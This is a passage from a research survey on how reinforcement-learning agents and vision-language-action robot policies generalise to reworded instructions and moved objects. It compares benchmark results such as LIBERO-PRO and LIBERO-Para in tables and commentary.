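| None (random choice of object and surface) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Random word vectors, averaged | 86 | 49 | 48 | 99 | 15 | 39 |
| Small transformer with no pretraining | 91 | 58 | 61 | 99 | 3 | 36 |
| BERT's word vectors without context | 89 | 62 | 64 | 99 | 36 | 55 |
| Full BERT, averaged | 93 | 77 | 76 | 99 | 57 | 49 |
| Full BERT, extra attention layer, typing errors in training | 89 | 74 | 73 | 98 | 70 | 70 |
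| People following the same instructions | | | 75 | | | 69 |

The encoders perform almost equally well on template sentences. In the putting task they all scored 98% or 99% in unseen layouts, so a test of new placements alone would have shown almost no difference between them. Introducing two synonyms reduced the untrained transformer's score to 3%, well below the 17% expected from picking an object and a surface at random. It behaved more like the lookup agent in the toy example, which does nothing useful when a sentence is not on its list.

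Pretraining on text made the largest difference when the wording changed but the goal stayed the same. When only the small object's name was replaced with a synonym, full BERT scored 94% on the putting task and the untrained transformer scored 48%. BERT's isolated word vectors already encode the similarity between "cup" and "mug", but they did much worse than the full model, which represents each word in the context of its sentence. The gap was widest when both nouns changed.

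Typing errors in human instructions were a separate problem. Averaged BERT scored 49% on putting instructions typed by people, below the 56% of an encoder that had no pretrained weights but was trained with simulated typing errors. The researchers simulated these errors by giving each letter a 1% chance of being replaced with one from a neighbouring key during training, which raised one BERT agent's score from 43% to 70%. Splitting words into fragments, as BERT does, also helps because a misspelt word still contains familiar pieces. The score on human wording therefore depends on two separate abilities, knowing what words mean and recognising badly typed ones.

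The human column tests more than phrasing, because some instructions name the wrong object. One person saw the toy train and asked for a tractor. Five other people who played the game scored only about 70% to 75%, partly because the instructions were vague or mistaken. The best agents matched those scores, which suggests that the agents were near the ceiling for these instructions.

### A frozen language model as the policy

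SHIFTT uses its language model only to encode the instruction, whereas LLaRP, an agent by Szot and colleagues, passes both the instruction and a sequence of camera images through LLaMA, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The LLaMA weights and the image encoder stay frozen. Reinforcement learning trains only two small networks, one that converts image features into inputs LLaMA can process and one that converts LLaMA's output into a choice of action.

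LLaRP controls a simulated robot that has to find and move household objects. It earns reward for completing the task and for intermediate steps such as picking up the right object. After training on 150,000 instructions, it succeeded in 42% of 1,000 test tasks. Its success rate was 38% on paraphrased instructions and 45% on tasks that required new behaviour.

All the test tasks take place in houses that the agent never trained in, and the objects start in new positions even in the training houses. Szot and colleagues did, however, run the training instructions in both kinds of house, which gives a baseline for the cost of an unfamiliar house. The table compares LLaRP with the same general design trained from scratch, with 2 billion parameters and no pretrained language model (success rates in per cent):

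| Test | Example or description | LLaRP | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training instructions, training houses | "Find an apple and put it away in the fridge" | 99 | 90 |
| Training instructions, new houses | The same | 96 | 90 |
| *Paraphrases, new houses* | | | |
| Reordered, with new verbs | "In the fridge, stow an apple" | 92 | 59 |
| Everyday context | "I am hungry for something sweet and healthy" | 34 | 4 |
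| Irrelevant extra sentence | "There is a pear on the counter", then the usual request | 32 | 13 |
| Object described by appearance | "the round red fruit" | 26 | 3 |
| Furniture described by position | "to the right of the kitchen counter" | 8 | 3 |
| *New behaviour, new houses* | | | |
| Object held out of these instructions | "Find an orange and put it away in the fridge" | 95 | 58 |
| Three objects instead of at most two | An apple, a pear and a banana | 47 | 15 |
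| Condition | One task if the fridge is open, another if not | 39 | 1 |
| Every object of a kind | "Put all the apples in the fridge" | 0 | 0 |

The agent trained from scratch performed as well in new houses as in its training houses, but it lost 31 points when the instruction sentence was reordered and its verb replaced, compared with 4 points for LLaRP. LLaRP's pretrained language model helped a great deal with unfamiliar wording but little in unfamiliar houses. The from-scratch agent's scores on the reworded test varied by about 13 points between runs, but the gap between the two agents is much larger.

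The averages of 38% and 45% make new behaviour look slightly easier than paraphrases, but this depends on which tests went into each group. Fetching an unfamiliar orange is much like fetching an apple. The paraphrase group, however, includes phrases such as "the receptacle to the right of the kitchen counter", which require the agent to know where the furniture stands in a house it has never been in, as well as to understand the wording.

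LLaRP's 39% on conditional instructions is lower than the score of about 50% that an agent could reach by always carrying out the same half of the instruction, since the fridge was open half the time. LLaRP typically went ahead without checking whether it was open. Adding an irrelevant sentence to a request sometimes led the agent to move an object that neither the request nor the extra sentence had mentioned.

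High scores in new houses are weaker evidence of generalisation here than they would be for a robot arm, because the agent never has to adjust its reach to a new placement. It chooses among 70 ready-made skills such as "pick(apple)" and "navigate(sofa)". If the robot stands near the apple and its gripper is free, the simulator puts the apple in the gripper, so a new placement only changes where the agent has to search.

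Replacing LLaRP's language model with a 13-billion-parameter version raised the overall score from 42% to 46%, though in a single run. Szot and colleagues also trained LLaRP by imitation, using demonstrations from a finished LLaRP agent. Reinforcement learning gave better results than imitation when the number of practice episodes equalled the number of demonstrations, and this held for every number they tried.

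### Prompt overfitting

LLaRP preserves the language model by keeping its weights frozen. *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (Aissi, Romac and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when reinforcement learning changes those weights. Its agents interact with their environments only through text. At each step, the model receives a prompt listing the goal, the possible actions, what the agent can observe and, where relevant, what it is carrying, and assigns a probability to each possible action.

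The agents used PPO to learn BabyAI-Text, a game in which they move around a grid described in words, and a game of household tasks that requires common sense about where things belong. The researchers wrote the same information in four formats, each containing everything an agent needs to choose well. The first puts each item on its own line, the second changes the order of the items, the third wraps them in tags like those of a web page, and the fourth is written as prose.

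In the household game, training on the line-by-line format raised the success rates of two versions of the language model Flan-T5 from at most 45% to over 90%. But success fell by more than 30 points when the prompt switched to flowing prose. In BabyAI-Text, switching to tags caused a similar fall. Aissi and colleagues call this prompt overfitting, which they define as a significantly higher expected reward with a training format than with another format containing the same information.

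This changes more than an unseen-phrasing test does, because the whole prompt takes a new form, including the list of actions as well as the sentence that states the goal. The agent may fail because it no longer finds the goal in the text, or because it misreads its options. The models were also sensitive to format before any reinforcement learning, so training didn't create the whole problem.

Measurements of the models' internal vectors support that reading. In the smallest Flan-T5 model, the vectors for two different situations in the same format had a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means that they point the same way. The vectors for the same situation in two formats had a similarity of only 0.38. Training on one format left both figures practically unchanged. Reinforcement learning had taught the model to act well without making it represent the situation independently of the format.

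The obvious remedy is to train on all four formats. This evened out the success rates but lowered the peak, and the vectors still grouped by format. Aissi and colleagues then tried a contrastive loss, an extra training term that pulls together the vectors for one situation in different formats. Writing s for a situation and zᵢ(s) for its vector in format i, the term is:

max(‖zᵢ(s) − zⱼ(s)‖² − ‖zᵢ(s) − zᵢ(s′)‖² + 1, 0)

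It reaches zero only when the same situation in another format is closer than a different situation s′ in the same format, by a margin of at least 1. The agent still practised the game in a single format and met the others only through this term. A fifth format, absent from both kinds of training, provided the fair comparison in the household game:

| Model | Practice in all four formats (%) | Practice in one format plus contrastive loss (%) |
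|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 78 million parameters | 77 | 92 |
| Flan-T5, 780 million parameters | 80 | 86 |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion parameters | 66 | 76 |

The method requires pairs of prompts known to mean the same thing, which are easy to produce when a program writes the prompts and harder when people do. The results in BabyAI-Text were also less consistent. GPT-Neo, for example, still did worse with flowing prose than with the other formats, although the contrastive loss had included prose prompts.

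### CrafText

CrafText combines varied language with a world that is hard to master, where placing a single stone can require collecting wood, making a table and a pickaxe, and mining the stone. GPT-4 wrote five or six wordings for each goal, some plain and some elaborate. For example, a test paraphrase of "Place a stone one block to the left of the furnace" begins "Put a stone block just left of the smelter".

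The simulator picks an instruction at the start of each episode and then creates a new world. Every score, including the one on training instructions, therefore measures performance on new layouts. Despite its name, the "new objects" test evaluates agents on new goals. For example, it might ask for a square of stone after the agent has trained on squares made of plants.

Volovikova and colleagues compared four agents. PPO-T appends a sentence vector from a frozen, compact version of BERT to the image features. PPO-T+ does the same after GPT-4 has rewritten the instruction as a step-by-step plan. A third agent uses FiLM, and Dynalang learns to predict future images and text and uses these predictions to choose actions. Each had 48 hours of training on one graphics processor. These are their success rates on tasks of medium difficulty:

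| Agent | Training instructions | Paraphrases | New objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-T | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| PPO-T+ | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| FiLM | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Dynalang | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The first three agents lost more points on new goals than on paraphrases. PPO-T, for instance, lost 4 points on paraphrases and 18 on new goals. PPO-T+ did best on new goals, perhaps because GPT-4 could break an unfamiliar request into familiar steps. Of these three agents, PPO-T+ also lost the most on paraphrases. Volovikova and colleagues suggest that a reworded instruction led GPT-4 to write a plan unlike the ones from training.

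The overall drops of 8 and 10 points understate how much paraphrasing hurts these agents on tasks they can do, because their scores were already low with the training instructions. If an agent fails 60% of the time with familiar instructions, most of its failures have nothing to do with wording, and paraphrasing cannot lower its score on episodes it already fails. On conditional tasks, such as collecting one thing before placing another, the FiLM agent scored 0.07 with training instructions and 0.10 with paraphrases. On the game's standard achievements, where it was competent, it fell from 0.76 to 0.53, and PPO-T+ fell from 0.70 to 0.48.

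Even those achievement scores may partly reflect luck. All the agents also received a small reward for any new achievement, whether or not the instruction asked for it. An agent that ignored the instruction and worked through the usual achievements would sometimes complete the requested one on the way, much as CoinRun agents ran into the coin.

Dynalang's figures deserve the least trust. Its overall score on paraphrases is 0.05, and its scores on the four types of task are 0.00, 0.09, 0.13 and 0.10. No weighting of the four types produces both that overall score and PPO-T's, so the 0.05 may be a misprint.

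### Moving language-model agents to new environments

More recent work on language-model agents has tested much larger changes than a new room or a new sentence. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, in one of five text environments at a time, then tested each agent in all five. The environments were an online shop, question answering with a search engine, crafting in a Minecraft-like game, the household tasks of ALFWorld, and BabyAI.

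Training in ALFWorld raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score there from 27% to 92%. Across the five environments, the average gain was 51 points for the smaller model and 41 for the larger when the agent was tested in the environment it had trained in, and about 3 points for both models in environments it had not trained in.

Within one environment, the agents adapted to tasks unlike those they had practised. Training the larger model only on the easier shopping tasks raised its score on the harder ones from 17% to 78%. So the small average gain in other environments doesn't mean that these agents had only memorised their training tasks. Moving from the shop to ALFWorld changes the vocabulary, observation format, available actions and required knowledge all at once. It is not a test of unseen placements or unseen phrasing, and a drop in performance doesn't show which change caused it.

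After training in BabyAI, the larger model's score in the online shop fell from 29% to 10%. The likely cause is the list of valid actions that BabyAI supplies at every step. Xi and colleagues concluded from the transcripts that the agent had come to rely on this list. Without it, the agent often failed to produce a valid action. As with prompt formats, the trained behaviour depended on a feature of the text unrelated to the goal. Scores also fell for agents that had first trained elsewhere. One that had learned the crafting game scored 38% in the shop, then 23% after further training in BabyAI.

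## Robot policies tested with moved objects

The simulated agents in the previous section trained in a new layout almost every episode, but robot policies usually learn from a few dozen demonstrations per task, with the objects in nearly the same places each time. Such a policy can succeed by going to the spot where the mug has always been, like the replay agent in the toy example.

### How remembered positions can earn a high score

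*Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders, 2026) reports that LIBERO's starting regions are only 2 to 5 centimetres wide. An arm that always goes to the middle of a 5-centimetre square is never more than about 3.5 centimetres from the object's centre, which is often close enough for a grasp. With so little variation, a policy needs few demonstrations. In *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?* (2026), π0.5 reached 75.0% success on LIBERO's Spatial suite after fine-tuning on a total of 25 demonstrations across all ten tasks.

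The policy in *Hetero-Associative Visuomotor Memory* (Wang, 2026) works by recall. It stores every frame of the demonstrations with the movement that followed. At test time, it compares the current images, arm position and instruction with the stored frames and blends the recorded movements, weighting the closest matches most. It repeats this lookup every eight steps rather than blindly replaying a recording. On the Goal suite, counting the instruction separately in the matching raised the success rate of recall alone from 8% to 94%. With a small network that corrects the recalled movement, one memory for all 40 tasks scored 92.2% on LIBERO. A score above 90% on LIBERO therefore doesn't show that a large model works differently, though it may.

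### Shifting the target

Zhou and colleagues tested this by moving the target object in LIBERO's Object suite. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0, the predecessor of π0.5, fell to zero when the object was moved more than 0.2 "units", and that of π0.5 fell to zero beyond about 0.4. Zhou and colleagues do not define the unit. In *RageVLA*, Singh and Kanjilal (2026) calculated from the released files that 0.1 units is 7 centimetres, so the two limits are 14 and about 28 centimetres.

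They also reran π0.5 at each distance and compared it with their own policy, RageVLA, which estimates the position of every object and passes these estimates to the network that chooses the movements. The success rates below, in per cent, come from 200 episodes per distance and direction and exclude episodes that no policy could complete, for example because the object started beyond the arm's reach.

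| Shift | π0.5, first table axis | π0.5, second axis | RageVLA, first axis | RageVLA, second axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 97 | 97 |
| 7 cm | 91 | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| 14 cm | 60 | 61 | 88 | 94 |
| 21 cm | 40 | 19 | 91 | 84 |
| 28 cm | 11 | 8 | 87 | 55 |
| 35 cm | 0 | 0 | 83 | 52 |

Moving objects by 7 centimetres, which is more than the width of any starting region in LIBERO, lowered π0.5's score by less than 10 points. So π0.5 adjusts its movement to its visual input, at least over short distances. Zhou and colleagues' claim that even small offsets send the arm to the old location fits OpenVLA and π0 better than π0.5.

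### Removed and swapped objects

Zhou and colleagues also removed the target, a salad dressing, and the arm still went to where the dressing usually stood and closed on empty space. When they put a can of alphabet soup there instead, the arm grasped the soup. It also made almost the same movement when the instruction was gibberish. Each result is a single illustration without a success rate. Grasping at nothing is weaker evidence than it looks, because no demonstration shows a robot what to do when the object is missing.

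Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Affordance Field Intervention*, saw a real arm go to an object's old position while the object was in plain view elsewhere, and called this a "memory trap". Their π0 policy put a carrot in a pot in 17 of 20 trials with familiar positions and 6 of 20 with new ones. When the task was taking the lid off a pot, successes fell from 20 to 8.

LIBERO-PRO's main position test swaps objects instead of shifting one, so the motion learned in training ends at the wrong object. To succeed, the policy has to use both the instruction and its visual input. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *APT* that copying a training trajectory always fails on this test.

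On the Goal suite, π0.5 succeeded in 38% of episodes with swapped positions, while OpenVLA and π0 scored 0%. This suite is also the strictest test of whether a policy uses the instruction, because its ten instructions share one scene.

### Weak control or a remembered place?

A policy might also fail on a moved object because it was never trained to reach that far or at that angle, even if it detects the object correctly. In that case, a low score would be weak evidence that the policy relies on remembered locations.

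The best evidence on this comes from Emukpere and colleagues, who put five objects, including an apple and a mug, on a simulated table and gave instructions such as "grasp the mug". They mostly tested SmolVLA, a vision-language-action model with 0.45 billion parameters, and retrained it for each kind of layout. Besides success, they recorded whether the arm grasped any object at all, and whether it ended within 5 centimetres of the right one. Each row shows percentages of 100 episodes:

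| Where the objects stood | Grasped the right object | Grasped any object | Ended near the right object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions of 4 × 6 cm | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| Regions of 8 × 12 cm | 37 | 48 | 93 |
| Regions of 12 × 16 cm | 41 | 50 | 100 |
| Anywhere on the table | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| Anywhere, with only one object | 15 | 24 | 38 |
| Small regions, familiar object-region pairs | 44 | 57 | 100 |
| Small regions, new object-region pairs | 0 | 31 | 2 |

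For the last two rows, each object appeared in three of five regions during training and in the other two only at test time. Across all objects, the arm had practised reaching all five regions. In episodes with new object-region pairs, it ended near the requested object only 2% of the time, though it grasped something in 31%. Weak control can't explain the 2% rate; the policy had tied each object's name to certain regions.

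The results for regions of 12 × 16 centimetres support the objection, though. An arm that always went to the centre of such a region would end within 5 centimetres of the object in about half of the episodes at most. SmolVLA did so every time, so it must have been using its cameras. It then failed to hold the object in more than half of the episodes, and wrong grasps account for few of these failures. Success was still only 15% with a single object placed anywhere on the table, where there was no target to choose. Emukpere and colleagues mainly blame the choice of target, but finding and grasping an object were clearly weak too.

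Xu, Wang and colleagues built a system that intervenes when the arm stalls far from the target. It locates the object with a depth camera, moves the gripper towards it, samples several possible movements from π0 at that point, and picks the one that best approaches the object. Success with the moved carrot rose from 6 to 13 of 20 trials. In some of the failed trials, then, π0 could probably have handled the carrot if the arm had gone to the right place.

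Policies also fail for reasons other than remembered targets. Xu, Zhu and colleagues report that their own policy usually followed the instruction on the Goal suite's swapped layouts but sometimes failed to avoid obstacles, and its score there was low. *Bilinear Flow Policy* (2026) describes a test in which the task was to put a mug on a plate, and only the plate was moved. A comparison policy often failed to grasp the mug, even though the mug was in the same place as in training. Reaching the mug required no new motion, so the changed image alone seems to have caused these failures.

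I would expect most low scores to mix these causes.

### Inside and outside the trained region

How well a policy handles new object positions depends on where the objects were in its demonstrations. Xue, Deng and colleagues (2025) mapped this in *DemoGen* for a robot that presses a button. The policy receives no instruction, so its failures cannot come from misinterpreting one. They trained it on sets of demonstrations with different spreads of button positions, then tested it with the button at each of 441 points on a 30 × 40 centimetre area.

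A policy trained on one demonstration succeeded only when the button was near its demonstrated position. With nine demonstrations spread over the table, the policy succeeded over an area much more than nine times as large, which shows that it could interpolate somewhat between demonstrated positions. Adding many more demonstrations within the same part of the table barely extended the outer edge of this area, so the policy could hardly extrapolate. Interpolation was also harder with a smaller button, which requires more precision.

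No fixed number of demonstrations suffices. Xue and colleagues studied a task that required fitting a peg into a socket with a tolerance of 1 centimetre, and varied the positions of both over a 40 × 40 centimetre workspace. Going from 100 to 150 demonstrations improved performance by 37%, and the next 50 added only 6%. Pretrained image encoders and 3D input both helped, but neither removed the need for demonstrations that covered the workspace.

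Many tests of "unseen" positions stay inside the trained region. *GAE* (2025) divides a table into a 7 × 10 grid and tests on cells absent from training, but these cells can lie between trained ones. *Render and Diffuse* (2024) explicitly tests within the outline of the demonstrated positions, and finds the edges of the workspace hardest when demonstrations are sparse. Good results on these tests are evidence of interpolation. Results are worse outside the outline, and none of the correction networks that Wang tried could extrapolate past the demonstrated workspace.

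Training with objects placed across the whole table may not be enough either. When Emukpere and colleagues increased their training set for fully random placement from 10,000 to 100,000 demonstrations, SmolVLA's success rate went from 2% to 1%. The success rate of π0.5, with only its action-producing part trained, rose from 4% to 6%. However, their default run of 30,000 updates, each on 128 samples, is too short to go through the larger set even once, so longer training might have made better use of the data.

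### Position scores in 2026

The best learned policies now succeed in more than half of LIBERO-PRO's swapped layouts. These are success rates in per cent:

| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA and π0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 20 | 17 | 38 | 8 | 21 |
| APT, best version | 62 | 24 | 10 | 12 | 27 |
| Reasoning model of Tang and colleagues | – | – | – | – | 58 |
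| RageVLA, larger version | 62 | 96 | 38 | 43 | 60 |

The top two averages are too close to rank, and they mean different things. Singh and Kanjilal trained RageVLA on about 130,000 generated demonstrations in which nearly every object was in a new position. They didn't copy LIBERO-PRO's swaps, but random placement over the whole table can produce the same layouts, so the test falls within the range of placements RageVLA was trained on. The policy depends on the positions it detects. Shuffling the list of positions while leaving the images unchanged cut success in the original Object layouts from 96.5% to 21.5%. The detector learned from exact positions supplied by the simulator, and a real robot would need another source for them.

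In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained their model on LIBERO's ordinary layouts, so the swapped positions were new to it. It is a general reasoning model with 27 billion parameters that learned by reinforcement learning, without demonstrations. Before each move it reasons in words and outputs the next gripper position, and a conventional controller moves the arm there. Swapping the objects lowered its success rate from 74.4% to 57.5%, while π0.5's fell by 76 points. Leaving the movement to a controller probably helps, since the model doesn't need to have practised each reach. However, the model is slow, taking about 4 seconds to reason before each move on fast hardware.

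A policy can fail when objects are moved and still score well above zero overall on LIBERO-PRO, because the overall score also averages in tests where the old motion still works. OpenVLA scores 52% overall despite its zeros for position. The 62.2% that *Beyond Which* (2026) reports is also an overall score, so it doesn't show how well that policy handles moved objects.

Systems that write a program for each task can do better still. Singh and Kanjilal cite ASPIRE, in which a language model writes and debugs robot code using tools for perception and motion planning. With its strongest model, ASPIRE comes close to full success on moved objects, but the scores are not directly comparable because it used its own test layouts and extra depth information. In a test on the Goal suite, the two most successful language models took roughly an hour per task to write the code, at a cost of $12 to $18.

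## Robot policies tested with reworded instructions

LIBERO gives each task one fixed instruction, so fine-tuning on it doesn't expose a policy to different wordings of the same task. Any ability to handle new wording has to come from earlier training and remain after fine-tuning.

### How researchers write and check paraphrases

In recent studies a language model writes the paraphrases, and the main difficulty is preventing it from changing the task. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 for ten rewrites of each LIBERO instruction in each of five styles. They told it to keep every object, colour, spatial relation and goal, and to leave vague whatever the original left vague. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared each rewrite with the original and rejected it unless both would require a competent robot to do exactly the same thing. A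 further filter removed rewrites whose sentence vector had a cosine similarity below 0.55 to that of the original.

The judging model made 115 of the 118 rejections. Sentence vectors are poor at detecting small changes of meaning. One rewrite changed the task from placing an object to dropping it, yet still had a similarity of 0.93 to the original instruction.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Para*, a different team from the developers of OpenVLA-OFT, used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write and check their paraphrases. They varied the wording of the action and the name of the object separately, then combined the two. These are some of their changes:

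| What changes | Rewording of "turn on the stove" |
|---|---|
| Verb | "Fire up the stove" |
| Object name | "Turn on the cooktop" |
| Added word | "Carefully turn on the stove" |
| Sentence structure | "Go to the stove and turn it on" |
| Polite request | "Could you turn on the stove?" |
| Hint | "The stove is still off" |

Some replacements describe an object by its use, such as "cooking surface" for the stove. Li and colleagues also include a set of instructions with typing errors, such as "ramekn" for "ramekin".

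Both teams had people check whether the paraphrases kept the original meaning, with very different results. Kim and colleagues showed 205 pairs of sentences to 15 people and asked whether both sentences would lead to the same successful behaviour in the scene. A majority said yes for 204 pairs, and at least 12 of the 15 said yes for 183. Most of the disagreement concerned indirect requests such as "The stove is still off", which could also be read as a remark.

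In the other study, one author labelled all 240 paraphrases that the robots had received and judged that 78 of them, about a third, changed the task. The judging model had passed every one, but the author used a stricter test, asking whether a robot that did exactly what the original instruction required would also have done exactly what the paraphrase required. The share is large, even allowing for the fact that the labels are the opinion of one person who knew the hypotheses.

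Excluding the 78 rejected paraphrases did not change the conclusions. On the Goal suite, OpenVLA's loss fell from 36.8 to 31.8 points and OpenVLA-OFT's from 10.4 to 8.6, and every recalculated loss stayed within the original 95% interval. On the rejected Goal paraphrases alone, the losses were 55.8 and 17.3 points. Larger losses are expected there because a policy that correctly followed an instruction whose meaning had changed would fail the original success check.

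### LIBERO-Para

LIBERO-Para contains 4,092 paraphrases of the ten instructions in LIBERO's Goal suite, where a policy can't identify the task from the scene. Of these, 870 reword only the action, 259 reword only the object, and 2,963 reword both. Kim and colleagues ran each paraphrase five times on each of seven models, about 143,000 episodes in all. The table gives success rates in per cent. The last two columns separate paraphrases that replace the object's name from those that keep it, sometimes with a word added, as in "gas stove".

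| Model | Parameters (billions) | Original instructions | All paraphrases | Object name kept | Object name replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 4.7 | 98.8 | 76.0 | 89.4 | 63.8 |
| π0.5 | 3.3 | 97.6 | 71.4 | 88.5 | 56.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on Goal | 7.5 | 97.9 | 64.7 | 90.0 | 41.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all four suites | 7.5 | 96.1 | 63.7 | 90.4 | 39.4 |
| X-VLA | 0.9 | 97.8 | 62.1 | 80.2 | 46.1 |
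| VLA-Adapter | 0.6 | 98.2 | 46.3 | 66.2 | 29.1 |
| π0.5, only the action part fine-tuned | 3.3 | 78.6 | 39.1 | 50.0 | 30.2 |

The models lost between 22.8 and 51.9 points, and for most of them new object names caused most of the loss. OpenVLA-OFT trained on Goal, for example, lost 8 points when the paraphrase kept the object's name and 56 when the name changed. Training the same model on four times as many tasks made almost no difference. With so many episodes, chance has little effect on these averages, but they all come from ten tasks in a single scene.

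Kim and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. The training instructions use only one name for each object, so the policy never has to learn that a stove is also a cooktop. A misunderstood verb matters less because few actions suit each object. Once the policy has identified the stove, it can do little except turn the stove on or put something on it. Very indirect instructions, phrased as questions or hints, still lowered the average success rate to 48%, compared with about 65% for verb synonyms, though both figures include paraphrases that also reword the object.

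The study by Li and colleagues supports the finding about names. Their prompt required each paraphrase to keep the original instruction's object references, and on the same suite OpenVLA-OFT lost 10 points and π0.5 lost 7. These losses are close to the 8 and 9 points lost in LIBERO-Para when the object's name stays the same.

Weaker policies also struggle with other changes. The original OpenVLA lost 37 points on these Goal paraphrases. On the Spatial suite, it lost 15 points with synonyms, 29 with typing errors and 48 with restructured sentences. Restructuring may have caused the largest drop because it rearranges the phrase that identifies the right bowl, such as "between the plate and the ramekin".

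To find out how the policies failed, Kim and colleagues compared the gripper's path in each failed episode with the average path of the successful ones, after aligning the paths to allow for differences in speed. Depending on the model, 80% to 96% of failures lay further from that average than any success did. The arm was usually doing something else entirely rather than narrowly missing its grasp. We would expect this if the policy had picked the wrong task, though the distance can't show which task, if any, it was attempting.

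They also propose a measure of how far a paraphrase is from the original:

D = 1 − (K + T)/2

K measures how well the paraphrase preserves the key words. It is the average, over the original's content words, of each word's cosine similarity to the closest word in the paraphrase. T measures how similar the two sentences' grammar is. The number of edits needed to turn one sentence's grammatical tree into the other's is divided by the total number of nodes in both trees, and T is 1 minus the result. Success falls as the distance D rises in all seven models, with correlations from −0.67 to −0.88. When each paraphrase is weighted by its distance, the fully fine-tuned π0.5's score drops from 71.4 to 65.4. VLA-Adapter's drops from 46.3 to 36.1, because its successes come disproportionately from mild rewordings.

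Yin and Zhang (2026) ran LIBERO-Para separately in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* and got similar results for VLA-Adapter (46.8%) and π0.5 (73.6%). SmolVLA's score fell from 72.0% to 4.5%. Models in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) score between 51% and 82%, so LIBERO-Para is not yet close to saturation.

### Different benchmarks, different rankings

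LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus, another extension of LIBERO, also report scores for changed instructions. Zhou and colleagues define LIBERO-PRO's change as rephrasing that preserves the intent of the task. *LIBERO-Plus* (2026) describes its own as rewriting by a language model. Neither definition settles which words change or by how much, and the choice can reverse a ranking. Dalal, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment*, report scores for the same two models on both benchmarks, which the table sets beside their LIBERO-Para scores (success rates in per cent):

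| Model | LIBERO-PRO, rephrased | LIBERO-Plus, language | LIBERO-Para |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | 91.1 | 85.1 | 46.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 74.4 | 81.5 | 64 to 65 |

VLA-Adapter leads by 17 points on LIBERO-PRO and trails by about 18 on LIBERO-Para. The reversal may be partly because LIBERO-Para uses only the Goal suite and different teams ran the tests. Even so, a claim that a policy is "robust to language" means little unless it describes the paraphrases tested.

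### What a drop shows, and what its absence leaves open

A clear drop in performance on paraphrases proves that the policy's behaviour depends on how the instruction is worded. It does not prove that the policy understood the original instruction, since the lookup agent from the toy example, which recognises only exact sentences, would show the largest drop.

A stable score is harder to interpret, because a policy that ignores the instruction will also score the same when the wording changes. Zhou and colleagues report severe sensitivity to even minimal paraphrasing in the introduction to LIBERO-PRO, but in the results section they describe apparent stability and attribute it mostly to overfitting. Li and colleagues found that paraphrasing clearly hurt OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 only on the Goal suite, the one suite where neither ever succeeded when given another task's instruction.

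Typing errors can help to show whether a policy scores equally well on paraphrased instructions because it ignores the text. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), GR00T N1.7, a robot policy from Nvidia, scored 61.5%, 62% and 61% at three increasing levels of paraphrasing. With increasingly severe typing errors, it scored 61%, 56% and 42.5%. Misspellings would not have affected a policy that ignored the text, so this can't explain the flat paraphrase scores. The scores may still have stayed flat because the paraphrases were mild.

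### The effect of a single word

LIBERO-Para averages results over thousands of sentences, whereas *Rephrase Before You Act* (Watts and Cui, 2026) searches for pairs of instructions that differ by one edit but lead to very different success rates. π0.5 turned on a LIBERO stove in 100% of episodes when told to "switch on the stove" and in 2% when told to "switch on the hot plate". On another task, replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered its success rate by 56 percentage points.

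They also tested π0 on simulated copies of a real tabletop setup, where some effects were odder. Changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised the success rate by 44 percentage points. Calling the eggplant purple raised it by 61 points on one task and lowered it by 30 on another. Earlier researchers had fine-tuned this version of π0 on several phrasings of each task, so such training had not removed its sensitivity to wording.

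These are extreme cases, since a language model proposed the candidates and the researchers kept the pairs with significant differences. They tested 426 pairs on π0.5 without correcting for the number of tests, and estimate that chance alone would produce about 21 significant results. A difference of 98 points over 50 episodes per phrase is too large to be due to chance. Among pairs for tasks in π0.5's fine-tuning data, 44% differed significantly by at least 18 points. For other tasks the figure was 5%, about the rate expected from chance.

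"Hot plate" is a debatable paraphrase of "stove". It is an ordinary name for a small electric cooker, but it contains the word "plate", and LIBERO's Goal scene has both a stove and a plate. A person would work out that the stove is meant because it is the one that can be switched on. A policy that has learned to associate "plate" with the crockery may not, and would then fail because the two names clash rather than because it had never learned the synonym.

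Watts and Cui removed eight of their 23 significant sets for π0.5 because the losing phrase could have referred to more than one object. They kept the swap of "plate" for "dish", although the checking prompt for LIBERO-Para gives "dish" as an example of a word to reject because it could mean either the plate or the bowl.

### Searching for the best phrase

Watts and Cui tested how much a policy could gain from better wording alone. For each task, they had a vision-language model write 16 rephrasings, scored them in simulation, and showed the model the scores before it wrote the next 16. After three rounds, they took the best phrase and measured its success again, partly or wholly on layouts that had not been used to select it.

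With the standard instructions, π0 did 21 points worse on tasks that included a noun absent from its training language than on the rest. With the best phrases, the gap shrank to 3 points. The wording therefore caused much of the apparent inability to do new tasks. However, finding the best phrase requires many scored attempts at the task, so the search measures what is possible but is not a practical remedy.

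For π0.5, the results depended on whether the task was in the fine-tuning data (success rates in per cent):

| Wording | Fine-tuned tasks | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction | 97 | 52 |
| Deliberately convoluted | 47 | 48 |
| Best phrase found | 99 | 66 |

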